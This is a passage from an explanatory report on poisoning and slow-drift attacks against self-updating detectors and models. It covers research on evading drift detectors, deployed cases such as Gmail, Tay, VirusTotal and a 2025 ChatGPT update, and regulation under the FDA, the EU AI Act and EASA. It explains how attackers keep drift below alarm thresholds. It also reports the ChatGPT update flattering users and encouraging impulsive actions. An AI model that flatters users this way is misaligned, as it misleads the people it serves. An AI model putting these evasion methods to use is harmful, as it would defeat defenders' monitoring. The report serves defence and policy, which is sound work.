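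Stronger attacks sometimes did worse. One of the two drift detectors, CADE, measures how far a file is from the centre of the nearest known class. Large changes fooled the classifier but could make a file so unusual that CADE sent it to the analysts. Adding more poisoned files could also make an attack less effective, because CADE has to represent the differences between them and placed them further away when there was no room left near the centre of the harmless class.

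The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures distance from the boundary between classes. A heavily altered file could lie so far on the harmless side of the boundary that Transcendent treated it as typical. Large changes could therefore succeed against Transcendent even when they failed against CADE.

Yang and colleagues still report high success rates for both evasion and poisoning. They added all the poison before one round of retraining, so they did not test a gradual attack. A gradual attacker would avoid large changes anyway, so the effect that helped CADE might not hinder them much.

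### Drift too slow to trigger an alarm

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured how slow drift has to be to escape detection. The experiments don't test poisoning, because the model doesn't learn from the drifting data.

Hong trained four simulated robots to move, and trained a separate network for each robot to predict its next sensor readings. The alarms compared the network's prediction errors with a fixed baseline, taken from the first 300 steps of each run. For the remaining 700 steps, Hong added a false offset to the robot's speed readings and increased it by the same small amount at every step.

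The alarm almost always went off when the rate of increase was above a certain threshold, and almost never when it was below. The threshold varied between robots and between alarm settings. In the most common family of alarms, less sensitive settings raised the threshold from about 0.0003 per step to 0.004. Using a larger prediction network made almost no difference.

Drift below the threshold went undetected for all 700 steps of the run, but a longer run might have triggered the alarm. At 0.0003 per step, the false amount had reached only 0.21 by the end, and it was still growing while the baseline stayed frozen.

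None of the alarms detected a false amount that swung up and down every 100 steps, even at the strongest setting. Hong attributes this to the ups and downs cancelling out. The small size of the swinging drift may also have contributed, because at a setting of 0.01 it never exceeds 0.01, while the steady drift reaches 7 by the end of the run.

One robot, the one-legged Hopper, often fell before any alarm went off. When the drift was 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the alarms needed about 50 steps of new data. Hopper also fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift, so drift did not cause every fall. The company's alarm could also come too late. If an intruder only needs uploads to rise by 0.25 standard deviations to reach the target, the theft can succeed after five days, while the frozen comparison takes ten days to raise an alarm.

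### Proven limits on adaptive poisoning

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the average harm poisoning can do over the long run. The attacker in this proof sees the model at every step and can choose each poison point in response. According to the paper, earlier proofs covered only attackers who don't react as the model learns, and even Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons a stored dataset all at once.

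At each step, the model receives a poison point with probability v and an honest point otherwise. The attacker may choose any point within a stated set. To find a limit, the defender chooses a function λ that gives every possible state of the model a number, and then looks for a constant B such that

current harm + expected λ after the update − current λ ≤ B

for every state and every poison point the attacker could send. When we add up this inequality over many steps, almost all the λ terms cancel, because each state's λ is added at one step and subtracted at the next. Divided by the number of steps, what remains shrinks toward zero, so the average harm can't exceed B. Any suitable λ gives a valid limit, and a well-chosen one gives a tighter limit.

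For example, Kloft and Laskov's average-out detector moves its centre 1/n of the way to each new point. Let the harm be the centre's displacement D, and suppose poison points must lie within one radius of the original centre. The expected change in D per update is then at most (v − D)/n. If we choose λ = nD, the left side of the inequality is at most D + (v − D) = v. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data (v = 0.05) therefore can't keep the centre more than 0.05 radii from its original position on average. Kloft and Laskov's cap is slightly higher, at 0.053, because their attacker can place poison further out as the ball moves.

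Bose and colleagues worked out such limits for two kinds of learner, one that estimates an average and one that separates two classes with a linear boundary. They calculated limits for linear image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, then tried three kinds of attack on them. The measured harm always stayed below the proven limit. They also applied the method to a linear model that scores how helpful or correct a chatbot's answers are.

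The proven limits can also help engineers choose a learner's settings, mainly the size of each update and the strength of regularisation. Regularisation pulls the weights back toward zero, which stops poison from building up indefinitely. Some combinations of settings left the classifier far more exposed than others. Bose and colleagues use related tasks to choose the settings, weighing ordinary performance against the proven limit.

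The company couldn't rely on this proof yet. Like Kloft and Laskov's proof, it assumes that honest data always come from the same distribution. It also limits only a long-run average, while a thief needs just one moment when the detector is further off than usual. In the image tests, harm meant poor performance on ordinary images. The company could instead define harm as missing known thefts, which the method allows, but it would still need a linear detector. Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work.

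### What robustness costs

Many of these defences make a detector slower to adapt or cause more false alarms. Hoffman argues that making a system more robust generally makes it less accurate. Machine-learning systems use any pattern that helps them predict, including patterns that an attacker can fake. In his example, an image classifier learns to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If developers stop it from using snow, an attacker can no longer fool it by adding some, but the classifier loses a useful clue.

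Hoffman notes that training a detector on disguised malware traffic can make it worse at recognising undisguised malware traffic. Defenders may therefore have to choose which of the two to detect better. He also sees a conflict between resisting attacks and adapting, since a detector has to learn from new threats without learning what the attacker wants to teach it.

Some experiments support him. For instance, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' boxes of safe weights could make a model much worse at learning a new task. Hoffman similarly reports that monotonic malware classifiers, which an attacker can't fool by adding harmless features to malware, are less accurate overall. But defenders know what these classifiers protect against and can combine them with other tools.

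Other results suggest that greater robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Su and colleagues' tests on small images, CoTTA and ROID were the adaptive classifiers least affected by poisoning, and they also made the fewest errors without an attack. Hoffman himself says that cybersecurity accounts for only a tiny fraction of research on robustness, and that researchers are developing forms of adversarial training that reduce accuracy less.

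The conflict with adaptation is harder to avoid, because the company can't tell the intruder's increase from the design team's by upload volume alone. The company can ease this conflict by having teams register new projects before their uploads grow. An analyst can then approve the design team's increase and leave the alarm at 0.5 for everyone else. To get the same exemption, the intruder would have to falsify the project register as well as the traffic.

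## Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, on recorded data or on systems they had set up. People outside research have also changed deployed systems, or tried to, through the data those systems receive. Four cases have enough public documentation to examine: Gmail's spam filter, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the malware collection VirusTotal, and a ChatGPT update in April 2025. None is a confirmed gradual-drift attack on an anomaly detector, and the ChatGPT case apparently involved no attacker.

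### False reports to Gmail

Gmail users can correct the spam filter by marking a message as "not spam". Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly abuse this feature by reporting huge amounts of spam as harmless. He counts at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein worked on Google's defences against abuse, so this is an insider's account.

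The spammers were trying to poison the filter, which learns from labelled examples to tell wanted mail from unwanted mail. The intruder in the running example has to keep each upload below the alert threshold for it to enter the training window. Spammers don't have this constraint, because they can report a message as "not spam" after the filter has caught it.

Bursztein's account is good evidence that criminals try to poison deployed models, but he doesn't say whether any of the campaigns changed the filter's decisions or whether the spammers increased their reports slowly. A group that spread its reports over many months would be harder to distinguish from honest users who disagree with the filter.

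Bursztein advises developers to limit how many training examples each user can contribute, or to give less weight to each further report from the same user. If each report counts half as much as the one before, all the reports from one account count for less than two full reports, however many it sends. A spammer can respond by using more accounts. Bursztein writes that limits on each account or internet address are a major reason for the busy black markets that sell both. On an open service, an attacker's share of the training data therefore depends partly on the price of an account.

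Attackers also send false feedback to make good content look bad. According to Bursztein, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in the app stores. He doesn't describe a model learning from those ratings, so this may not have been poisoning. But it shows that people will organise to send false feedback in bulk.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* reports that Tay began posting racist and genocidal replies within 24 hours, after about 90,000 tweets. Microsoft took it offline.

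MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" in *Case Studies Page*, an early version of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. According to the entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, and ordinary users coordinated to exploit this. The poisoned data led Tay to produce more offensive material.

At least some of Tay's tweets have a simpler explanation than learning. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, reports that anyone who told Tay "repeat after me" could make it post whatever they typed next, which a program can do without learning anything. But Walker adds that Tay was designed to learn from its interactions, and Zeus News reports Microsoft's claim that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it. Popular Science says that Tay generated some of the worst tweets itself.

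Even those tweets don't prove that users had changed the model, because Tay might have picked up offensive language from its original training text or have been responding only to the hostile message it had just received. A better test would have been to ask Tay the same innocent questions before and after the campaign, from accounts that took no part in it, and see whether the answers got worse. In a statement to Popular Science, Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", which could mean either that Tay repeated users' words or that it learned from them.

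The episode was also over within about a day, so it provides almost no evidence about gradual attacks. It is strong evidence that strangers will quickly join forces to misuse a public system, but weak evidence that they can poison one.

### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

The VirusTotal service checks files with more than sixty antivirus engines. Ceschin and colleagues explain that researchers commonly use the results to label training files for malware detectors. They may trust one chosen engine or combine the verdicts of several. If enough engines mislabel a file, the mistake can enter the training data of many detectors.

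*Case Studies Page* credits Christiaan Beek and his team at the security company McAfee with discovering the suspected attack. There had been an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The investigators found that someone had uploaded many samples of this family in a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time (when source code is turned into a working program). The investigators concluded that someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite one original file into many variants. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors still labelled them as the ransomware.

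According to the catalogue entry, the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family. Hoffman says only that the uploads "may have been" an attempt to do so. His caution seems right, because the entry contains no evidence that any vendor trained a model on the variants or that any detector became worse.

The motive is also unclear. Someone may have wanted detectors to learn from broken files and raise false alarms, or may have wanted to find out which rewritten versions the antivirus engines would still recognise. Bursztein describes underground services that let criminals test malware against antivirus software for this purpose. However, a careful criminal would probably avoid testing on VirusTotal, since antivirus vendors use its collection.

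Several publications mention the case, but they should count as one report because they all go back to McAfee's investigation. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the description in MITRE's catalogue almost word for word and labels it a MITRE case study. Hoffman cites only MITRE's catalogue.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April and realised by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

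OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers so that training makes higher-scoring ones more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the main training signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.9 − 0.4w overall and the flattering one scores 0.7 + 0.2w, so training favours the flattering answer once w is above one third. Two changes that each raise w by 0.2 would both pass if tested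 separately from a starting weight of 0. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores 0.78 while the honest one scores 0.74.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the fault. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings and other measures suggested that they liked it. In the example above, users prefer the flattering answer by 0.9 to 0.5, so a trial that relies on their ratings would favour the faulty model. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

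OpenAI did not mention an attacker in its account. The company had earlier said, in an explanation quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The model changed in a single release, so this wasn't gradual drift during use. But the case shows that a model trained partly on user feedback can change for the worse and still pass its developer's tests. Laboratory experiments have shown that attackers can use false ratings to change a model, but we can't tell from this incident how many false ratings they would need against a commercial chatbot.

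### Grading the four cases

| Case | Did the model learn from live data? | Was there an attacker? | Was the change gradual? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Yes, from user reports | Yes | Unknown, and any effect is also unknown | Bursztein, from inside Google |
| Tay, 2016 | Designed to, but how much it learned is unclear | Yes, a coordinated group of users | No, it took less than a day | Microsoft's statement and press reports |
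| VirusTotal | Antivirus labels changed, but any effect on models is unconfirmed | Probably, but the motive is unclear | No, the uploads came within a short time | McAfee, through *Case Studies Page* |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes, from user ratings, before release | None mentioned | No, it came in one release | OpenAI |

Gmail provides the strongest case of attempted poisoning, because Google identified both the attackers and their method. ChatGPT provides the best evidence that feedback can damage a deployed model, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. No case has both a confirmed attacker and a confirmed change in what the model had learned.

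The number of entries in a catalogue like MITRE's is a poor guide to how common attacks are. MITRE (2024) says the case studies it added that year came from real attacks or from realistic red-team exercises, in which security staff act as attackers. *Case Studies Page* lists eleven cases, eight of them carried out by researchers or red teams. Only two of the eleven, Tay and VirusTotal, are described as poisoning.

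### Reasons to expect few gradual attacks

Hoffman reports that vendors generally don't see attacks on their models as a significant threat, because they use the models in limited roles alongside other tools, which may still catch an attacker who fools the model. His evidence is a 2021 talk by the researcher Sadia Afroz about attacks on commercial malware detectors, so it is one expert's view rather than a survey of vendors. Citing the same talk, he says that malware disguised in experiments is rarely a real threat, because it stops working or another tool detects it.

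Many security services also supervise their models closely, according to Hoffman. If staff review new training data and test each version before release, an attacker has fewer opportunities than against the company's unsupervised detector. If a vendor trains one shared model on data from many customers, it is also harder for an intruder at one of them to supply a large share of that data.

Attackers often also have easier methods, such as evasion, which doesn't require changing the model. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable web domains so that the filter would classify the message as trustworthy.

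Other attackers target the computers and software around a model. The main example in MITRE's 2024 announcement is a data leak involving Ray, a program that developers use to run AI software across many machines. Trend Micro, a security company, says attackers increasingly target the infrastructure that supports AI. It submitted a case to MITRE that it says is based on a real poisoning attack on a cloud-hosted model. An attacker who can replace a stored model or edit its training data directly doesn't need to spend weeks sending it inputs to change it gradually.

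Many criminals also have good reason to hurry. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, people began using stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers. Bursztein writes that Google's existing anomaly detector caught the mining because the computers' use of resources changed drastically. A miner who increased the load evenly from zero to full over a month might have been harder to detect, but would have earned only half as much that month as at full load. Gradual attacks make more sense for someone who wants a single valuable result and can wait for it, such as the thief in the running example.

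Some vendors and attackers do seem to pay attention to the weaknesses of learned detectors. Hoffman reports that Microsoft's antivirus service includes three monotonic models. He also cites a report that a unit of the Chinese military bought foreign antivirus products, probably to look for ways to defeat them. Both examples mainly concern evasion, though, so they don't show that either side expects gradual poisoning.

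### Why successful attacks may stay hidden

A successful gradual-drift attack raises no alert, so the victim may never learn that it happened. The four cases above were all easier to notice. Spammers sent Gmail huge numbers of reports, and Tay posted its replies in public. The ransomware uploads caused an unusual rise in reports, and the change in ChatGPT was obvious within days of its release. Public records will therefore underrepresent slow changes relative to sudden ones.

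A company that discovers a gradual attack also has reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the details could alarm customers and help other attackers. According to *Case Studies Page*, contributors should make sure they have permission to share a case, which leaves out any that the victim wants to keep secret. These incentives make underreporting likely, but we can't infer from them how much of it there is.

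Suppose a thorough search of public reports found no gradual-drift attacks, and each attack had an independent chance d of becoming public. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, we could say with 95% confidence that the expected number of attacks in the period searched was below about 3/d. That limit would be six if half of all attacks became public, and 300 if only one in a hundred did. Finding no reports would therefore be good evidence against frequent attacks that victims usually discover and report, but poor evidence against attacks that almost always stay hidden.

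The lack of alerts is not evidence of hidden attacks either, because a network with no attacker would look the same. Investigations of thefts discovered in some other way would be more informative. If the company's customer database appeared for sale, investigators could run a record of the forty-gigabyte upload through old versions of the detector to find out when it stopped raising an alert. They could then retrain the detector without the infected laptop's earlier traffic to see whether that traffic had caused the change. Both tests require the company to have kept its old models and training records, but a detector with a thirty-day window deletes those records unless someone has arranged to save them.

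## Rules for systems that change after approval

A regulator examines one version of a self-adapting system before approving it, but people may soon be relying on another. If a hospital device retrained every night and each version needed its own approval, the manufacturer would have to apply 365 times a year. The regulator could forbid learning during use, but then the device couldn't adjust to new patients or equipment. As a compromise, US and EU law let the manufacturer set out future changes in advance and have them assessed together with the device.

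The company's intrusion detector probably falls outside all of these rules, which cover medical devices, aircraft and the uses that EU law treats as high-risk. But regulators in those fields face the same problem as the company, so the company could borrow their methods.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 makes an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

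- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

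FDA issued a new edition in August 2025, which keeps this structure.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart activity and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it catches, must stay within an agreed margin of the original device's. FDA leaves the figures blank, but if the original caught 95% of episodes and the margin were two percentage points, the retrained monitor would have to catch at least 93%.

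If a retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and stays within the margin, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If the model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must apply again to claim this as a use of the device, because the plan didn't cover prediction.

A manufacturer will probably also have to apply again if it makes a planned change in a way the plan doesn't describe, for example by judging the model against a different standard of correct answers. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that most such changes still require one under the new edition.

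### Automatic updates

FDA's recommendations also apply to devices that update themselves, including ones that learn continuously. But FDA promises only to consider plans for automatic updates, which it regards as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic changes and discuss them with the agency before applying, but it doesn't prescribe any particular limit. For the monitor, a manufacturer might propose a fixed range for the alarm threshold, or a proven limit on how far the model's weights can move.

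Frequent updates are hard to combine with the testing that FDA recommends. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites, and someone has to establish the correct answer for each case. Repeated testing also gives bad models more chances to pass by luck. If a new inadequate model is tested each night and has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes in thirty nights is about 79%. FDA also asks manufacturers how they will limit what developers learn about reused test data.

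### Small steps under a change plan

Suppose an attacker poisons the monitor's training data so that each update lowers its sensitivity by half a percentage point. If the manufacturer compared each model only with the previous one, every update would be within the two-point margin, and after ten updates the monitor would catch only 90% of unstable episodes. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the last version and the original, which serves here as a frozen reference model. Leaving aside sampling error, the fifth update would fail the comparison with the original because it would lower sensitivity to 92.5%.

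Under the protocol FDA recommends, if an update fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. This protects patients but doesn't trigger a new assessment of the device. Updates that pass don't trigger one either, however many there are. When the manufacturer later applies for some other change, it should summarise the updates it has made, but FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again.

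The version used for comparison can also change. Many US devices reach the market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. But once FDA clears a later version in a new application, other devices can be compared to that version.

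An attacker can also do harm while keeping performance within the margin. Suppose 1% of unstable episodes follow a rare pattern, and the attacker trains the monitor to miss all of them. If it still catches 95% of the others, its overall sensitivity falls only to about 94%, so the update passes. FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk groups and difficult cases they will test separately. Those tests would catch this attack if they included the rare pattern.

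In one of many example questions in an appendix, FDA also asks what controls will prevent or identify malicious additions to the training and test data. FDA doesn't specify what a good answer would contain. Password protection for the database wouldn't be enough if the attacker's records arrived through the same channel as everyone else's.

### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to put them through a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same organisation goes on using it (European Commission, *Article 43*). A substantial modification is either a change that may affect compliance with the Act, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Recital 128*).

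The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This resembles the FDA's approach, but neither the article's exception nor the recital sets a numerical limit on how far a system may change.

Suppose the monitor's European provider documents weekly retraining and a minimum sensitivity of 93%. If an attacker lowers sensitivity from 95% to 94% in twenty small steps, it stays within the documented range, so the change would probably not trigger a new assessment. If sensitivity fell to 92%, the exception would no longer apply and the provider might need a new assessment, but someone would first have to measure the drop.

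A provider could also argue about what it had determined in advance, since it planned the retraining but didn't plan for an attacker to supply the data. The exception covers changes to "the high-risk AI system and its performance", so describing the retraining procedure without setting limits on performance may not be enough. Companies and regulators are still discussing such questions. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) addresses substantial modification and is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

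Article 15 of the Act deals with the attack more directly. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs ("feedback loops"). The company's detector has a loop of this general kind because it learns from the thefts it misses. Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These duties apply whether or not a change counts as a substantial modification, but the article doesn't specify which defences would be sufficient.

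The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

### Aviation and frozen models

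The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far focused on models that engineers train and freeze before approval. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

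Supervised and unsupervised learning differ in whether the training data have labels. Either kind of model can stop learning before it enters service or continue afterwards, so this description doesn't show that EASA now accepts learning in operation. EASA's notice of the proposal doesn't mention the question. A manufacturer would be wise to assume it still needs a frozen model.

Freezing a model prevents a gradual-drift attack from changing it between releases, but an attacker could still slip misleading data into the recordings that engineers use to train the next version. The manufacturer could find the damage before release only if its tests covered the affected situations. Retraining can also create a feedback loop if pilots follow a frozen model's advice and engineers then train its successor on records of those flights. A November 2025 EASA presentation included the AI Act's requirement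 to examine data for bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

### NIST's guidance on poisoning

Manufacturers who have to explain their defences against poisoning can consult NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks used in earlier sections. The OECD notes that it pairs each category of attack with possible mitigations and assesses their limitations. The taxonomy also covers all the main learning methods, including reinforcement learning and federated learning.

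One mitigation for poisoning is to clean the training data before the model learns from them. A gradual attacker's records can pass such filters, so a manufacturer could follow the guidance on cleaning data and still be vulnerable. NIST's taxonomy can help check whether a change plan has left out a known kind of attack, but NIST doesn't approve products, and the taxonomy doesn't require a new assessment when a system drifts.

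### What is binding so far

| Official text | Legal force in late 2026 | Possible consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's change plans | The law and each authorised plan bind the manufacturer, but the recommendations on what a plan should contain do not | Seizure of devices or a court injunction |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 43 | Law, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | None until the duties start |
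| EASA's 2025 proposal | Proposal | None |
| NIST's taxonomy | Guidance | None |

FDA states that a device whose manufacturer departs from the plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. This statement doesn't show how often FDA uses its powers. FDA's examples of manufacturers who go beyond their plans are all hypothetical, so they don't show whether it would notice a real departure. Noticing one depends largely on the manufacturer's own records, because a plan lets the manufacturer make changes without asking FDA each time.

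### The case for flexible rules

A frozen model can become unsafe too. Suppose a group of hospitals fits new blood-pressure sensors, and the monitor's sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%. If the hospitals see 100 unstable episodes a month and approval of a retrained model takes three months, the monitor will miss about 30 extra episodes during the wait. FDA lists new sources of the same input signal among the changes that may be suitable for a plan. With such a plan, the manufacturer could release the retrained model as soon as it passed the agreed tests.

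Flexibility may matter even more for generative AI. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), these devices can change through their prompts, their retrieval of information, or their underlying model. A plan that covered only retraining would miss changes to prompts and retrieval. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA also sees a risk that performance will worsen once a device is in use.

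The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. It hasn't decided, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the agency's paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI developers, who would benefit from lighter rules, but the sensor example shows that delay can also harm patients.

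Monitoring after approval can also miss a gradual decline unless the hospitals compare the monitor's results with those of its original version as well as with last month's.
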